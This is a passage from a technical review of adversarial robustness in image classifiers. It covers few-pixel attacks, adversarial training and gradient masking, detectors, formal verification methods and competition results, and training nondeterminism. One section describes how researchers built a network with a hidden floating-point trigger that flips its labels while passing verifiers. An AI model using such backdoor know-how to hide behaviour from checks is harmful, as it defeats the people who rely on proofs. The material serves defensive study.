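| L-infinity | 85–92% | 5–7% | 3–9% |
| L2 | 90–95% | 5–14% | 6–12% |
| L1 | 76–81% | 17% | – |
| sAT | 84.5% | 36.2% | 34.8% |
| sTRADES | 89.8% | 61.7% | 58.0% |

L1 is the sum of the sizes of the changes to all values. Attacks under an L1 limit tend to concentrate on fairly few pixels, which probably explains why L1 training helps more than the other two. On ImageNet, L-infinity training made little difference to a ResNet-50 under 20-pixel attacks. An ordinary version had 17.2% robust accuracy, compared with 16.9% and 20.3% for two L-infinity-trained versions.

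Training against one few-pixel attack also may not protect a network against another. On 100 ImageNet classes, a network trained with sAT had 61.2% robust accuracy when the attack changed 200 scattered pixels. When the 200 pixels formed two 10-by-10 squares, its robust accuracy was 10.0%, not much higher than an ordinary network's 4.0%. Training on such squares raised robust accuracy against them to 35.8%.

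### The cost in accuracy and computing

On CIFAR-10, sAT lowered ordinary accuracy by 9.4 percentage points and sTRADES lowered it by 4.1. On ImageNet, the network trained with sAT was more accurate than the ordinary one, at 86.2% against 83.0%, but the test had only 500 images, so the difference was 16 images.

The other drawback is the computation required. Each round of the attack takes about as much computation as an ordinary training step, so training with 20 rounds can take about 21 times as much. In *Fast Adversarial Training against Sparse Attacks Requires Loss Smoothing*, Zhong, Huang and Liu (2025) measured training times on one graphics processor of over five hours for a small network on CIFAR-10 and 325 to 359 hours on the 100 ImageNet classes.

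Training with one attack round instead of 20 takes less computation, but it cut robust accuracy from 36.2% to 0.0% with sAT and from 61.7% to 31.0% with sTRADES. One network trained with single-round sAT correctly classified 77.5% of unaltered images and 90.4% of images altered by the single-round attack, but none altered by sparse-AutoAttack. The network had learned to handle only one weak attack, a failure called catastrophic overfitting. Zhong and colleagues found that the weak attack was choosing the wrong pixels, so making its colour changes larger or smaller did not help.

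Researchers think this training is difficult partly because a small update to the weights can change which set of pixels is most damaging, making the training gradient jump. Changes to two separate sets of 120 pixels can be √720 = 26.8 apart in L2, whereas two changes to the same image that alter each pixel value by at most 8/255 are at most 3.5 apart. The loss is therefore much rougher for few-pixel training.

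Smoothing the loss made single-round training workable. Zhong and colleagues combined soft labels, which spread some probability over the other classes, with the two-part loss and random noise on the training images, and reached 63.0% robust accuracy after 50 minutes of training. With 20 rounds, similar additions raised sTRADES's robust accuracy to 65.5%, but its ordinary accuracy dropped from 89.8% to 82.2%. These robust accuracies were measured with sparse-AutoAttack and are probably slightly too high, since the 2026 search lowered plain sTRADES's robust accuracy by another 3.3 points on the same images.

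### Gradient masking

An attack that follows gradients may fail because no allowed change to the input causes an error, or because the gradients lead it away from the changes that do. The second case, called gradient masking, makes a network look more robust than it is.

Both sAT and sTRADES produce it, which is why Sparse-PGD did so much worse than random search against them. The sAT network still classified 75.0% of images correctly under the better version of Sparse-PGD, but only 35.2% under random search. The gradient attack therefore missed an existing error on at least 39.8% of the images. The sTRADES network classified 80.5% correctly under Sparse-PGD and 61.4% under random search.

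*Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* measured how misleading the gradients were. The correlation between the predicted and true effects of changing a pixel was −0.29 on the sAT network and −0.13 on sTRADES, so following the prediction was worse than ignoring it. Here too, checking each swap made the paper's own search more effective. On sTRADES, the search left 58.0% of images unbroken with checking and 87.2% when it accepted every swap.

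Masking is a natural side effect of this kind of training because the loss falls both when the network has fewer errors near the training images and when Sparse-PGD gets worse at finding them. Zhong and Liu also attribute masking to the limit on the number of pixels, which makes gradient steps work poorly for the reason given earlier. It is still unclear why the gradient-guided search beat random search by 3.4 points on sTRADES, since measurements of single moves suggested that the gradient should not help there.

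The attack used to measure robustness therefore matters as much as the resulting figure. Two older networks, trained against an attack called PGD0, kept 56.0% and 61.1% robust accuracy under PGD0, but only 2.4% and 4.5% under sparse-AutoAttack. A claimed defence deserves little trust until someone has tested it against attacks not used in its training, including a search that checks the network's output at every step.

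A standard set of attacks can miss errors if nobody adapts it to the defence. RobustBench, a public leaderboard of robust networks, tests them with AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks on the whole image. MeanSparse, an operation added to a trained network, scored 75.3% on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack but 73.1% under an attack adapted to it, which moved it from first place to second. Another network's score fell from 71.3% to 64.2% when the evaluators added adversarial images made on the network it was built from. The automated check for masking in *Auto-ART* (2026) caught 11 of 12 known cases, but with so few cases, the true detection rate could be as low as 64%.

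### Cleaning the image first

Other defences leave the network unchanged and try to remove the altered pixels from the image first. A 3 by 3 median filter replaces each pixel's value with the middle one of the nine values in the square centred on it. One altered pixel can move that middle value by only one place in the order, so a lone bright dot disappears.

An attacker who knows about the filter can group the changed pixels, because controlling five of the nine values is enough to control the median. With 20 pixels in a block of 4 by 5, the attacker sets the colour of every pixel in the block except the four corners, or 16 pixels in the filtered image. Random search uses only the network's scores, so it can run with the filter in place and find such blocks automatically. The filter also removes fine detail from unaltered images, which matters most when they are small.

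Pixel restoration avoids some of that damage by replacing only pixels that look out of place. Morshed and colleagues list a similar denoiser, which cleans selected patches of the image and has a reported success rate of 98.6% against one-pixel attacks. That figure is weak evidence of how the denoiser would fare against an attacker who knows about it, unless the search for attacks was run through the denoiser. The review rates its studies on reproducibility, variety of data and rigour, but not separately on testing against informed attackers, so a good rating doesn't show that a defence would withstand them.

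An attacker could also choose colours that don't stand out. In a test by Zhong and Liu, an attack changed a disc of 208 pixels, 0.4% of the picture, and shifted no colour value by more than a quarter of its range. An ordinary network's accuracy fell from 83.0% to 8.8%. Zhong and Liu did not test the attack against a restoration filter, but one that looks for extreme colours would detect little.

### Detecting altered images

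A detector raises an alarm instead of repairing the picture. *USAD* (Zhou, Tian and colleagues, 2026) tests a batch of incoming images by comparing the network's internal descriptions of them with those of a reference set of clean images. One statistic measures how widely the descriptions spread, and another measures how they change when random noise is added to the images. To set the alarm threshold, the program repeatedly mixes the two sets, splits them at random and recalculates the statistics. This shows how large a difference chance alone would produce, so the threshold can keep the rate of false alarms at a chosen level.

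The test detected nearly every attacked batch of only ten images when the changes were up to 4/255. An earlier, similar method caught 91% of batches of 100 but only 59% of batches of 20. Zhou and colleagues also tried an attack designed to evade their test and report that the attack failed. This is better evidence than most detectors have, although designers' own attempts to break a defence have often been too weak.

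The method raises an alarm for a whole batch and doesn't identify the altered image. A harmless change, such as a new camera, may also set it off. The reported results concern L-infinity and L2 attacks, so they don't show whether the method would detect a few recoloured pixels.

### Where robustness stands in 2026

The main leaderboards rank networks on faint changes to the whole image, not on few-pixel attacks. On CIFAR-10, with changes of up to 8/255, the leading network on RobustBench has 73.7% robust accuracy, compared with 44.0% for a well-known network from 2018. On CIFAR-100, the best figure is 42.7%. Progress on the CIFAR-10 list has stopped, at least for now. Bunzel (2026) surveyed the list's 98 robust networks in July, in *VanillaBench*, and the newest dated from 2024.

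Scaling up has made networks more robust, but not enough. Among three networks from 2021 trained with the same 100 million synthetic images, robust accuracy rose with size from 58.5% to 63.4% and then 66.1%. Better images also helped. In 2023, a network with the same basic design as the middle one reached 67.3% with only 20 million images from a newer generator, though other details of its training may also have differed. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues trained the current leader with 300 million images. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024), they found that earlier leading methods had used more computation than their level of robustness required.

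This robustness did not carry over to few-pixel attacks. The 2023 network with 67.3% robust accuracy fell to 3.1% when the 2026 search could change 20 pixels. Zhong and Liu's sAT and sTRADES networks for CIFAR-10 are small, and it is unclear how much the same increase in size and data would improve few-pixel training.

Newer architectures do better on ImageNet, where the usual limit is only 4/255. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) list robust accuracies of 42.2% for ResNet-101, 49.7% for the transformer ViT-B, 60.1% for ConvNeXt-L and 62.3% for Swin-L, another transformer. The last two have over four times as many weights as ResNet-101, which was also trained on a shorter schedule. ConvNeXt-L is convolutional, but it is almost the same size as Swin-L and scores within 2.2 points of it, so size and training seem to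 matter more than the choice between convolution and attention.

Making a network robust also lowers its accuracy on ordinary pictures. Bunzel compared 186 robust networks with ordinary ones. The table gives averages, with the loss of accuracy in percentage points.

| Images and limit | Robust accuracy | Loss against the same or a similar design | Loss against the best ordinary network |
|---|---|---|---|
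| CIFAR-10, L-infinity 8/255 | 53.4% | 7.6 | 12.0 |
| CIFAR-10, L2 0.5 | 76.4% | 3.5 | 7.7 |
| CIFAR-100, L-infinity 8/255 | 32.1% | 17.5 | 29.5 |
| ImageNet, L-infinity 4/255 | 46.7% | 8.5 | 17.9 |

The middle column better measures how much adversarial training reduces accuracy on unaltered images, because the best ordinary networks also have newer designs and often more training data. However, about half of the column's comparisons use a related design instead of an exact match. The last column may matter more to someone choosing a network to deploy. The CIFAR-10 leader gets 6.3% of unaltered images wrong, about 12 times the error rate of the best ordinary network.

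A network with high robust accuracy can still classify images differently from people. Reznik and colleagues generated 1,008 images on which two of four robust networks confidently disagreed, and asked 60 people to choose between the two labels. The four networks matched people's choices 49 to 51% of the time, but their average had to be near 50% because exactly one of the two disagreeing networks matches each choice. Better evidence comes from 17 other robust networks that weren't used to make the images. They agreed with people 67.3% of the time, while people agreed with one another 81.3% of the time.

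## Proving that no allowed change alters the answer

Attacks can miss errors and so overstate a network's robustness. Every image with a proof is safe, but proofs can understate robustness because the method may be too weak, or run out of time, to prove that a safe image is safe. True robustness lies between the share of images proved safe and the share that withstood the attacks.

### Specifications

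A verifier, the program that looks for a proof, needs a specification. *On the Verification of ML Systems and Models* (Dolcetti, Arceri and colleagues, 2025) divides this into a precondition, which defines a set of inputs, and a postcondition, which the outputs must meet for every input in the set. For robustness, the precondition defines the set of images near a test image, and the postcondition is that the margin is positive.

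Other specifications don't concern small changes. ACAS Xu, a system that advises aircraft on how to turn to avoid collisions, uses 45 small networks of 300 neurons each (a neuron computes a weighted sum and then applies a non-linear step). Each network has five inputs describing the positions and movements of two aircraft, and five outputs, one for each possible piece of advice. One specification requires that the network never advise "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is straight ahead and approaching. This requirement applies across a whole range of distances, angles and speeds, rather than just around one recorded encounter.

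Early verifiers took between seconds and days on these networks, and left some cases unfinished. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that three programs have now settled all 186 combinations of network and property, with a limit of 116 seconds for each. The property held in 139 cases. In the other 47, the programs found a counterexample, an input for which the network violates the property.

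A verifier may also return "unknown". It is sound if every property it reports as true is true, and complete if it reports every true property as true. Either is easy to achieve alone, because a program that always returns "unknown" is sound and one that always returns "true" is complete.

### Interval bounds

The simplest sound method works out the lowest and highest value that each neuron can take, layer by layer. Consider a network with two inputs, two neurons and a margin:

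h1 = ReLU(x1 + x2)

h2 = ReLU(x1 − x2)

margin = h1 − h2 + 0.1

ReLU, the usual non-linear step, replaces negative numbers with zero. Suppose the original input is x1 = 0.5 and x2 = 0.2, which gives a margin of 0.5. If each value may change by up to 0.1, x1 lies between 0.4 and 0.6, and x2 lies between 0.1 and 0.3.

1. The sum x1 + x2 is at least 0.4 + 0.1 = 0.5 and at most 0.9. It is always positive, so ReLU leaves it unchanged and h1 is at least 0.5.
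2. The difference x1 − x2 is at least 0.4 − 0.3 = 0.1 and at most 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5, so h2 is at most 0.5.
3. The margin is therefore at least 0.5 − 0.5 + 0.1 = 0.1.

This proves that none of the infinitely many allowed changes alters the answer, without testing any of them. But the bound is loose because interval arithmetic treats h1 and h2 as unrelated, even though they share their inputs. Here, h1 can be as low as 0.5 only if x1 is 0.4, and h2 can be as high as 0.5 only if x1 is 0.6, so both can't happen at once. In a deep network, this looseness usually grows with every layer until the bounds are too wide to prove anything.

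### Linear bounds

A tighter method keeps a formula for each neuron in terms of the inputs and puts in numbers only at the end. In the example both ReLUs receive positive values, so the margin is

(x1 + x2) − (x1 − x2) + 0.1 = 2·x2 + 0.1.

The x1 terms cancel, and the lowest value is 2 × 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.3. This is the true minimum.

The formula stops being exact when a ReLU's input z can be either negative or positive. If z ranges from l < 0 to u > 0, the graph of ReLU has a bend in that range, and the verifier encloses it between two straight lines:

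αz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l),

where α can be any number from 0 to 1. The program α,β-CROWN, which won the 2026 competition, adjusts such slopes by gradient steps to get the best bound.

If each input in the example can change by up to 0.2 instead of 0.1, x1 − x2 ranges from −0.1 to 0.7, so h2 is at most 0.875(x1 − x2) + 0.0875. Substituting this gives a margin of at least 0.125·x1 + 1.875·x2 + 0.0125. Since x1 is at least 0.3 and x2 is at least 0, the margin is at least 0.05, which still proves that the answer cannot change. Interval bounds give a lower bound of only −0.3 on the margin, so they cannot prove this.

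### Branch and bound

With changes of up to 0.24, the linear bound falls to −0.07. This doesn't mean that the network makes an error, only that the bound can't rule one out. Branch and bound deals with such cases by splitting the problem at the ReLU that caused the trouble:

- If x1 − x2 is positive or zero, the margin is exactly 2·x2 + 0.1. Since x2 is at least −0.04, this is at least 0.02.
- If x1 − x2 is negative, h2 is zero and the margin is x1 + x2 + 0.1, which is at least 0.32.

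Both branches are safe, so the property holds. In larger networks, the verifier splits any undecided branch again, either on another ReLU or by dividing the range of inputs. It stops when it has proved every branch safe or found a counterexample.

| Largest change to each input | Interval bound | Linear bound | True minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| 0.2 | −0.3 | 0.05 | 0.1 |
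| 0.24 | −0.46 | −0.07 | 0.02 |

Beyond 0.25 the property is false. At x1 = 0.5 and x2 = −0.1, for example, the margin is −0.1.

Splitting can take a very long time. Each undecided ReLU may be on or off, so 300 of them allow up to 2^300 combinations, a number with 91 digits. Probably no method can avoid this in every case, because deciding whether a ReLU network has a counterexample is NP-complete. *No Soundness in the Real World* credits this result to Katz and others in 2017. Solutions to NP-complete problems are easy to check, but nobody knows a method that always solves such problems quickly. A fast method for one would give a fast method for all of them.

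3-SAT, a known hard problem, can be rewritten as a question about a network's output. The task in 3-SAT is to decide whether some choice of true and false meets every condition in a list, where a typical condition is "a or b or not c". Let 1 stand for true and 0 for false. The neuron ReLU(c − a − b) then outputs 1 if that condition fails and 0 if it holds, and every other condition gets a similar neuron. Inputs can also lie between 0 and 1, so the network adds ReLU(x) − ReLU(2x − 1) for each variable x, which is zero when x is 0 or 1 and positive in between. The total of all these terms is zero exactly when the inputs are a choice of true and false that meets every condition. Proving that the total is always positive therefore means proving that no such choice exists.

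A problem that is hard in the worst case can still have easy cases. The competition included 100 networks built from such puzzles, with up to 100 variables, and four programs solved them all. The organisers knew which half of the puzzles had solutions, so they could also catch wrong answers, including 14 from one simple verifier.

Engineers save time by trying fast methods first and using a slow, exact solver only on the cases that remain. *Surrogate Neural Networks Local Stability for Aircraft Predictive Maintenance* (Ducoffe, Povéda and colleagues, 2024) applied this approach at Airbus to a network that predicts 81 stresses in an aircraft's structure from 216 loads. The requirement was that changing each load by up to 5% should not change any stress by more than 5%, with a fixed allowance for small stresses. Out of 1,000 test points, an attack found violations at 442, linear bounds proved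 554 safe, and the exact solver proved the last four safe. The sequence was 16 times faster than the exact solver alone. For a version of the network trained for longer, 23 points needed the exact solver. They took up 96% of the running time, and the sequence was only 3.4 times faster.

### Proofs for a few pixels

The methods above work well when the allowed inputs form a box, in which each value has its own range. If an attacker may change k particular pixels, the images do form a box: those pixels range over all colours and the rest stay fixed. But a few-pixel attacker also chooses where the pixels are, and the number of ways to choose k pixels out of N is

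N! / (k! (N − k)!).

A 28-by-28-pixel image of a handwritten digit has 306,936 pairs of pixels, 80 million triples and 15.6 billion sets of four. Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen (2025) say in *Tight Robustness Certification Through the Convex Hull of ℓ0 Attacks* that verifying one box for each set is infeasible beyond pairs.

One large box covering all the choices doesn't help either. Any pixel might be the one that changes, so the box must let every pixel take every colour. It then contains every possible image, and no useful classifier gives them all the same label.

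The few-pixel set isn't convex: as noted earlier, an image halfway between two allowed ones may break the limit. Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen worked out its convex hull, the smallest convex set that contains it. For each pixel i, let δ_i be the distance it has moved as a share of the distance to the end of its range, so that δ_i is 0 for an unchanged pixel and 1 for one turned fully black or white. In a colour image, δ_i is the largest of the three shares. The hull consists of all valid images with

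δ_1 + δ_2 + … + δ_N ≤ k.

For k = 1, the hull includes images with two pixels moved halfway, which a one-pixel attacker could not produce. These extra images don't loosen linear bounds, because a linear function always reaches its minimum over the hull at a corner, and every corner is an image the attacker could produce.

The minimum is also easy to compute. The verifier calculates how much each pixel alone could lower the function, then subtracts the k largest reductions from the function's value at the original input. For example, the function 2·y1 − 3·y2 + 7·y3 equals 3.95 at the point (−0.3, 0, 0.65). If each input can range from −1 to 1, the three inputs can lower it by 1.4, 3 and 11.55. If two may change, the minimum is 3.95 − 3 − 11.55 = −10.6, compared with −12 if all three may change. In the small network this example comes from, the improvement raises the lower bound on the final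 output from −1 to 0.05, which completes the proof.

The bound requires both the condition on the sum and the limits on each pixel's range. Without those limits, a single input could move twice as far as its range allows, and the bound would be 3.95 − 2 × 11.55 = −19.15. This happens even though the sets with and without the limits have almost the same volume in high dimensions, because the bound depends more on a set's shape than on its volume.

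By itself, the new bound often fails to prove that a whole image is safe. Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen tested it with k = 1 on the first 100 test images for each of eight small networks. An exact verifier, Calzone, had already established which images were safe. On a non-convolutional network for digits, the bound verified 94 of the 97 safe images. On four convolutional networks for digits, it verified 36 of 95, 57 of 93, 43 of 94 and none of 94. It verified none on the two networks for clothing or the one for CIFAR-10.

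Calzone checked an adversarially trained network on the 100 CIFAR-10 images. The network classified 70 correctly, and 61 of those were safe from every possible one-pixel change. Changing one pixel could therefore make the network misclassify exactly nine of the 70, or 13%. Su and colleagues' attack fooled ordinary networks on 23 to 35% of images, but those figures include only the images for which their search found a successful change.

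The new bound is more useful inside a larger program. *Boosting Few-Pixel Robustness Verification via Covering Verification Designs* (2024) introduced CoVerD, which picks large sets of pixels so that every possible choice of k pixels falls within at least one set. It tries to prove that the network's answer stays the same even if all the pixels in a set change. If that fails, it breaks the set into smaller ones. A proof for one set of 50 pixels covers 230,300 choices of four, so about 68,000 such sets could in principle replace 15.6 billion separate checks. CoVerD was 2.8 times faster than Calzone for four pixels and 5.1 times faster for five.

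With the convex-hull bound, CoVerD can verify larger sets of pixels because it no longer has to assume that all the pixels in a set change together. This made CoVerD 1.24 to 7.07 times faster on its hardest tests, with a geometric mean of 3.16. A single image could still take hours on eight data-centre graphics processors, and the time limit was five hours. The images were at most 32 by 32 pixels and the networks were small, so exact proofs remain far from covering the 20-pixel attacks on CIFAR-10 or the 50-pixel attacks on ImageNet.

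### Voting on incomplete images

In *Robustness Certificates for Sparse Adversarial Attacks by Randomized Ablation*, Levine and Feizi (2019) make many copies of an image, keep a small random selection of pixels in each, and blank out the rest. A network classifies every copy, and the label with the most votes is the final answer. This method does not require analysing the network's layers.

If an attacker changes k pixels, most copies may not contain any of them, and those copies get the same votes as before. When each copy keeps s of the image's N pixels, the chance that a copy contains at least one changed pixel is

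Δ = 1 − [(N − k)! (N − s)!] / [N! (N − k − s)!].

No label's share of the votes can rise or fall by more than Δ, so the winner is safe if its share is above 1/2 + Δ. If each copy keeps 45 of a digit's 784 pixels, one changed pixel gives Δ = 5.7%, and a share of 56% is enough. With eight changed pixels, Δ is 37.8% and the winner needs 88%.

These shares refer to all possible copies, which are far too many to run, so the system samples some of them and calculates a lower limit for the winner's true share. This limit has a small, chosen probability of being wrong, so the result is a statistical certificate rather than a strict proof. The certificate applies to the vote, not to the network's answer on the complete image.

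The median certificate covered 8 changed pixels for digits and 16 for ImageNet, compared with 4 and 1 for a similar method that used random noise. At the median, the digit system withstood actual attacks of up to 31 pixels, so its true robustness is probably between 8 and 31 pixels. Accuracy fell by about 2.3%. The method scales to large networks because it only needs to run them, but it must run them many times for each picture.

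Randomised smoothing applies the same idea to small changes across the whole image. Each copy keeps all its pixels, but the method adds Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ to every value. If a share p of the copies vote for the winner, no change with an L2 length below σΦ⁻¹(p) can alter the result. For p = 99% and σ = 0.1, the limit is 0.23. This matches the distance to a flat boundary in Ford and colleagues' formula, because a flat boundary is the worst case for the vote.

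### What verifiers could handle in 2026

The annual competition is the best guide to the state of the art because the organisers run every program on rented machines of equal cost. A correct answer earns 10 points and a wrong one loses 150. The competition has grown. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) lists 8 teams, while the 2026 results cover 13 programs. The winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 cases in the main track. The table shows its results on some of these cases.

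| Networks | Weights per network | Average time limit | Cases | Proved | Refuted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 116 seconds | 186 | 139 | 47 |
| ResNets, CIFAR-100 | 2.5–3.8 million | 100 seconds | 200 | 127 | 33 |
| ResNet, TinyImageNet (64 by 64 pixels) | 3.6 million | 100 seconds | 200 | 139 | 38 |
| Vision transformers, CIFAR-10 | 68,000–76,000 | 100 seconds | 200 | 123 | 0 |
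| Indoor objects, moving camera | 0.5–7.4 million | 3.5 minutes | 100 | 93 | 6 |
| VGG-16, ImageNet | 138 million | 20 minutes | 18 | 18 | 0 |

The α,β-CROWN team itself proposed the CIFAR-100, TinyImageNet and transformer tests, and left out images that a basic linear method could already verify. The remaining images are harder than average, so the success rates don't represent ordinary images.

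A network's size is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. VGG-16 has about 2,000 times as many weights as the transformers, yet α,β-CROWN proved all its cases. Some of these cases allowed changes to only one pixel, and others to all 150,528 input values. Where only some pixels could change, the specification named them in advance, so the allowed images formed a box. The result doesn't show that VGG-16 withstands an attacker who can choose which pixels to change. The transformers are harder to verify because attention multiplies values together, which requires looser approximations than ReLU does. Even though these transformers are tiny and each input value could change by only 1/255, 77 of their cases remained unresolved.

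One program, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 transformer cases, but some of those proofs may be wrong. ACT gave 10 wrong answers on other tests, and a false proof on the transformer cases would probably go unnoticed because the α,β-CROWN team had left out those in which an attack found an error.

The moving-camera test is the closest to the small shifts discussed earlier. For each picture, it gives every pixel the range of values it takes as the camera moves about a hundredth of a millimetre or turns about 0.00025 degrees. These movements are far smaller than a typical one-pixel shift. One-pixel shifts don't need this kind of proof because all eight can be tested directly.

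The runner-up, Vibecheck, settled 3,108 cases with no wrong answers. Its developers built it in two months with the AI programming tool Claude Code.

Certified accuracy is the share of all test images that a network classifies correctly and for which a verifier proves robustness. To raise it, certified training includes interval bounds in the loss, which leads to weights that give tight bounds. Kaulen trained six such networks for the 2026 competition and ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images for each, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. The table shows four of the networks.

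| Images and limit | Network | Ordinary accuracy | Certified accuracy | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Standard width | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Wide | 85.4% | 60.3% | 14.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Standard width | 57.2% | 35.5% | 1.3% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Wide | 41.9% | 28.4% | 4.0% |

At 2/255, the verifier proved a smaller share of images robust for the wide network than for the standard one, but it also left more undecided. The wide network's true robust accuracy could be anywhere from 60.3% to 74.6%, compared with 66.0% to 72.6% for the standard network, so the wide network may be more robust.

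Making a network provably robust greatly reduces its accuracy. At 8/255, the standard network has a certified accuracy of 35.5%, while the leading network on RobustBench is 73.7% accurate under attack and far more accurate on unaltered images. The leading network is also larger and was trained on far more data, so provability doesn't account for the whole gap.

### What a proof leaves out

A proof covers only the specified inputs and the exact weights that the verifier analysed. The arithmetic also limits the proof, though less obviously.

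Most verifiers analyze a network as if it computed with exact real numbers. A deployed network uses floating-point numbers, which have a fixed number of digits, so the computer rounds after every step. In 32-bit arithmetic, 2^24 + 1 − 2^24 is 0, because 2^24 + 1 needs one more binary digit than the format can hold. In 64-bit arithmetic it is 1. The order of operations also matters, since 2^24 − 2^24 + 1 is 1 in both formats. Graphics processors add numbers in an order that depends on the hardware, the software and the number of images they process together.

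*No Soundness in the Real World* (ICML 2025) shows how an attacker could exploit this. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity took a network for handwritten digits and added a neuron that computes a sum like the one above. The neuron's output depends on the precision of the arithmetic and can switch on a hidden part of the network that changes the labels. One such network classified 98.11% of the test digits correctly in 64-bit arithmetic and 0.11% in 32-bit. Other versions reacted to the order of addition.

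They then ran eight verifiers, some in several configurations, on the first 100 test digits. None was sound for the deployed networks. All of them missed the precision trigger and the hardest of the three order triggers, but they all caught the easiest order trigger. The hardest one didn't go off in any of the eight computing environments the researchers tried, but a sound verifier must cover every order that could occur. *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2020) had earlier found inputs that contradicted the proofs of two verifiers.

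These networks were built to deceive, so the finding doesn't mean that most existing proofs are false in practice. Rounding usually changes an ordinary network's scores very little, so it matters mainly when the proved margin is close to zero. The danger is greater when the network comes from someone the user doesn't trust. One remedy is to fix the precision and order of every operation in the deployed system and have the verifier follow them exactly. Another is to use fixed-point arithmetic, whose rounding errors are easier to bound.

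The competition has faced the same problem. Since 2026, the organisers have recomputed every counterexample in a fixed software environment. If a counterexample breaks the specification only when they allow an error of 0.0001 in the outputs, the program that found it gets its points, but the result can't overturn another program's proof. Verifiers can also have ordinary bugs. Even α,β-CROWN gave one wrong answer in the main track, and NeuralSAT, which came fourth, gave 94. The organisers hope eventually to require verifiers to produce proofs that a separate program can check.

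## Why retraining produces a different network

A proof of robustness covers one exact set of weights, and retraining almost never reproduces those weights. Even with the same data, design and settings, the new network classifies some images differently from the old one. Much of this difference arises because training amplifies tiny random variations. Networks also differ because the training examples leave some behaviour undetermined, and because new examples can overwrite what the network learned from old ones.

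### Sources of randomness

Chance enters training at several points:

- **Initial weights.** Training from scratch starts from random numbers.
- **Data order.** The program shuffles the pictures into batches, usually again for every epoch (one pass through the training set).
- **Augmentation.** It crops or mirrors each picture at random.
- **Random steps inside the network.** Dropout, for example, switches off randomly chosen neurons during training.
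- **Low-level arithmetic.** The order in which a graphics processor adds numbers, and therefore the rounding, can vary between runs.

A random number generator controls everything on this list except the arithmetic, and it repeats its choices exactly if it starts from the same number, called the seed. Variation in the arithmetic has no seed, so engineers can only switch it off. Doing so slowed training by about 15% in tests reported in *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization* (Summers and Dinneen, 2021).

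Summers and Dinneen measured each source of variation separately. For each one, they trained ResNet-14, a small convolutional network, 100 times on CIFAR-10, varying only that source. The networks were about 90% accurate.

| What varied between runs | Standard deviation of accuracy (points) | Images on which two runs disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| Initial weights | 0.23 | 10.7% |
| Data order | 0.25 | 10.6% |
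| Augmentation | 0.23 | 10.7% |
| Low-level arithmetic | 0.22 | 10.5% |
| All of these | 0.26 | 10.7% |
| One weight, by its last bit | 0.21 | 10.6% |

Rounding differences mattered as much as completely new initial weights, and varying all the sources of variation together caused no more disagreement than varying one. This is because, as the last row shows, even the smallest possible change to a single weight has nearly the full effect, so anything else that changes the weights will too.

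### One changed bit

Summers and Dinneen trained a network with all randomness fixed, then trained it again after changing one first-layer weight by the last bit of its 32-bit representation. Such a change might turn −0.0066514308 into −0.0066514313.

After one epoch, the two networks' accuracies were 25.74% and 25.56%. After the second they were 33.45% and 31.12%, and after the third 41.27% and 30.85%. The gap later closed, and the networks finished at 90.0% and 90.12%. But networks that differ in this way still disagree on about a tenth of the images, as the table shows.

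The result also holds for ResNet-18 on ImageNet, where changing one bit caused 20.6% disagreement and all sources together caused 20.7%. On handwritten digits, the single bit had a weaker effect, causing 0.30% disagreement compared with 0.56% for all sources. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with Respect to Test Sets* (Jordan, 2023) replicated the result on CIFAR-10 by multiplying one random weight by 1.001. After 128 epochs, this caused 5.14% disagreement, compared with 5.19% for different seeds. In short training runs, changing the single weight had less effect than changing the seed, so the amplification takes time.

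Training can be repeated exactly if every seed is fixed and the arithmetic is deterministic. This is useful for finding bugs but doesn't help with updates, because an update changes something on purpose. Adding a few photographs to the training set changes the batches, and Jordan found that changing only the first batch had an effect similar to changing one weight.

### How training amplifies a difference

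Take two copies of a network whose weights differ slightly. A step of gradient descent multiplies the difference by about

1 − ηH,

where η is the learning rate, which sets the size of the steps, and H is the curvature of the loss in the direction of the difference. In a valley of the loss, the curvature is positive. If η is 0.1 and H is 1, each step multiplies the difference by 0.9, so it fades away. On a ridge between two valleys, the curvature is negative. If H is −1, each step multiplies the difference by 1.1, and 200 steps multiply it by about 190 million. A difference of 5 × 10⁻¹⁰ has then grown to 0.1. Differences also grow in a very narrow valley, where H is above 2/η, because each step overshoots the bottom by more than the last.

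The loss of a linear classifier has no ridges. When Summers and Dinneen changed one bit in such a classifier, none of its test predictions changed. Adding a single hidden layer made training unstable.

The formula describes only small differences. *The Butterfly Effect* (Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues, 2025) tracked the distance between pairs of networks and found that it didn't grow exponentially over training as a whole.

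A more radical theory comes from Ly and Gong (2025), in *Fractal basin geometry and the limits to predictability and reproducibility*. They propose that the starting points leading to different solutions are so finely mixed that each has others arbitrarily close to it that end up elsewhere. To test this, they started pairs of training runs within a distance ε of each other and measured the share f(ε) that reached different solutions:

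f(ε) ∝ ε^φ.

If φ is 1, halving the initial difference between two networks halves the share of inputs on which they disagree. In a network with only four weights, φ was 0.08, so halving the share required an initial difference about 5,800 times smaller. In a deeper network that classified handwritten digits, φ was indistinguishable from zero over ten orders of magnitude of initial difference. Across that range, two of these networks disagreed on about 2.9% of inputs however close together they started. Half of the training labels in this experiment were deliberately corrupted, but Ly and Gong report the same pattern without corrupted labels. They call their theory a candidate explanation, which is fair because no computer can test arbitrarily small differences.

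A lower learning rate makes training more repeatable, but often makes the network worse. *Scalar Representations of Neural Network Training Dynamics* (2026) describes a related trade-off with training speed. At the learning rate where a network learned fastest, nearly every starting point was sensitive to small changes.

### When a small change matters most

Kwok and colleagues designed an experiment to find out when training is most sensitive:

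1. Train a network up to a chosen point.
2. Copy it, and slightly change the copy's weights.
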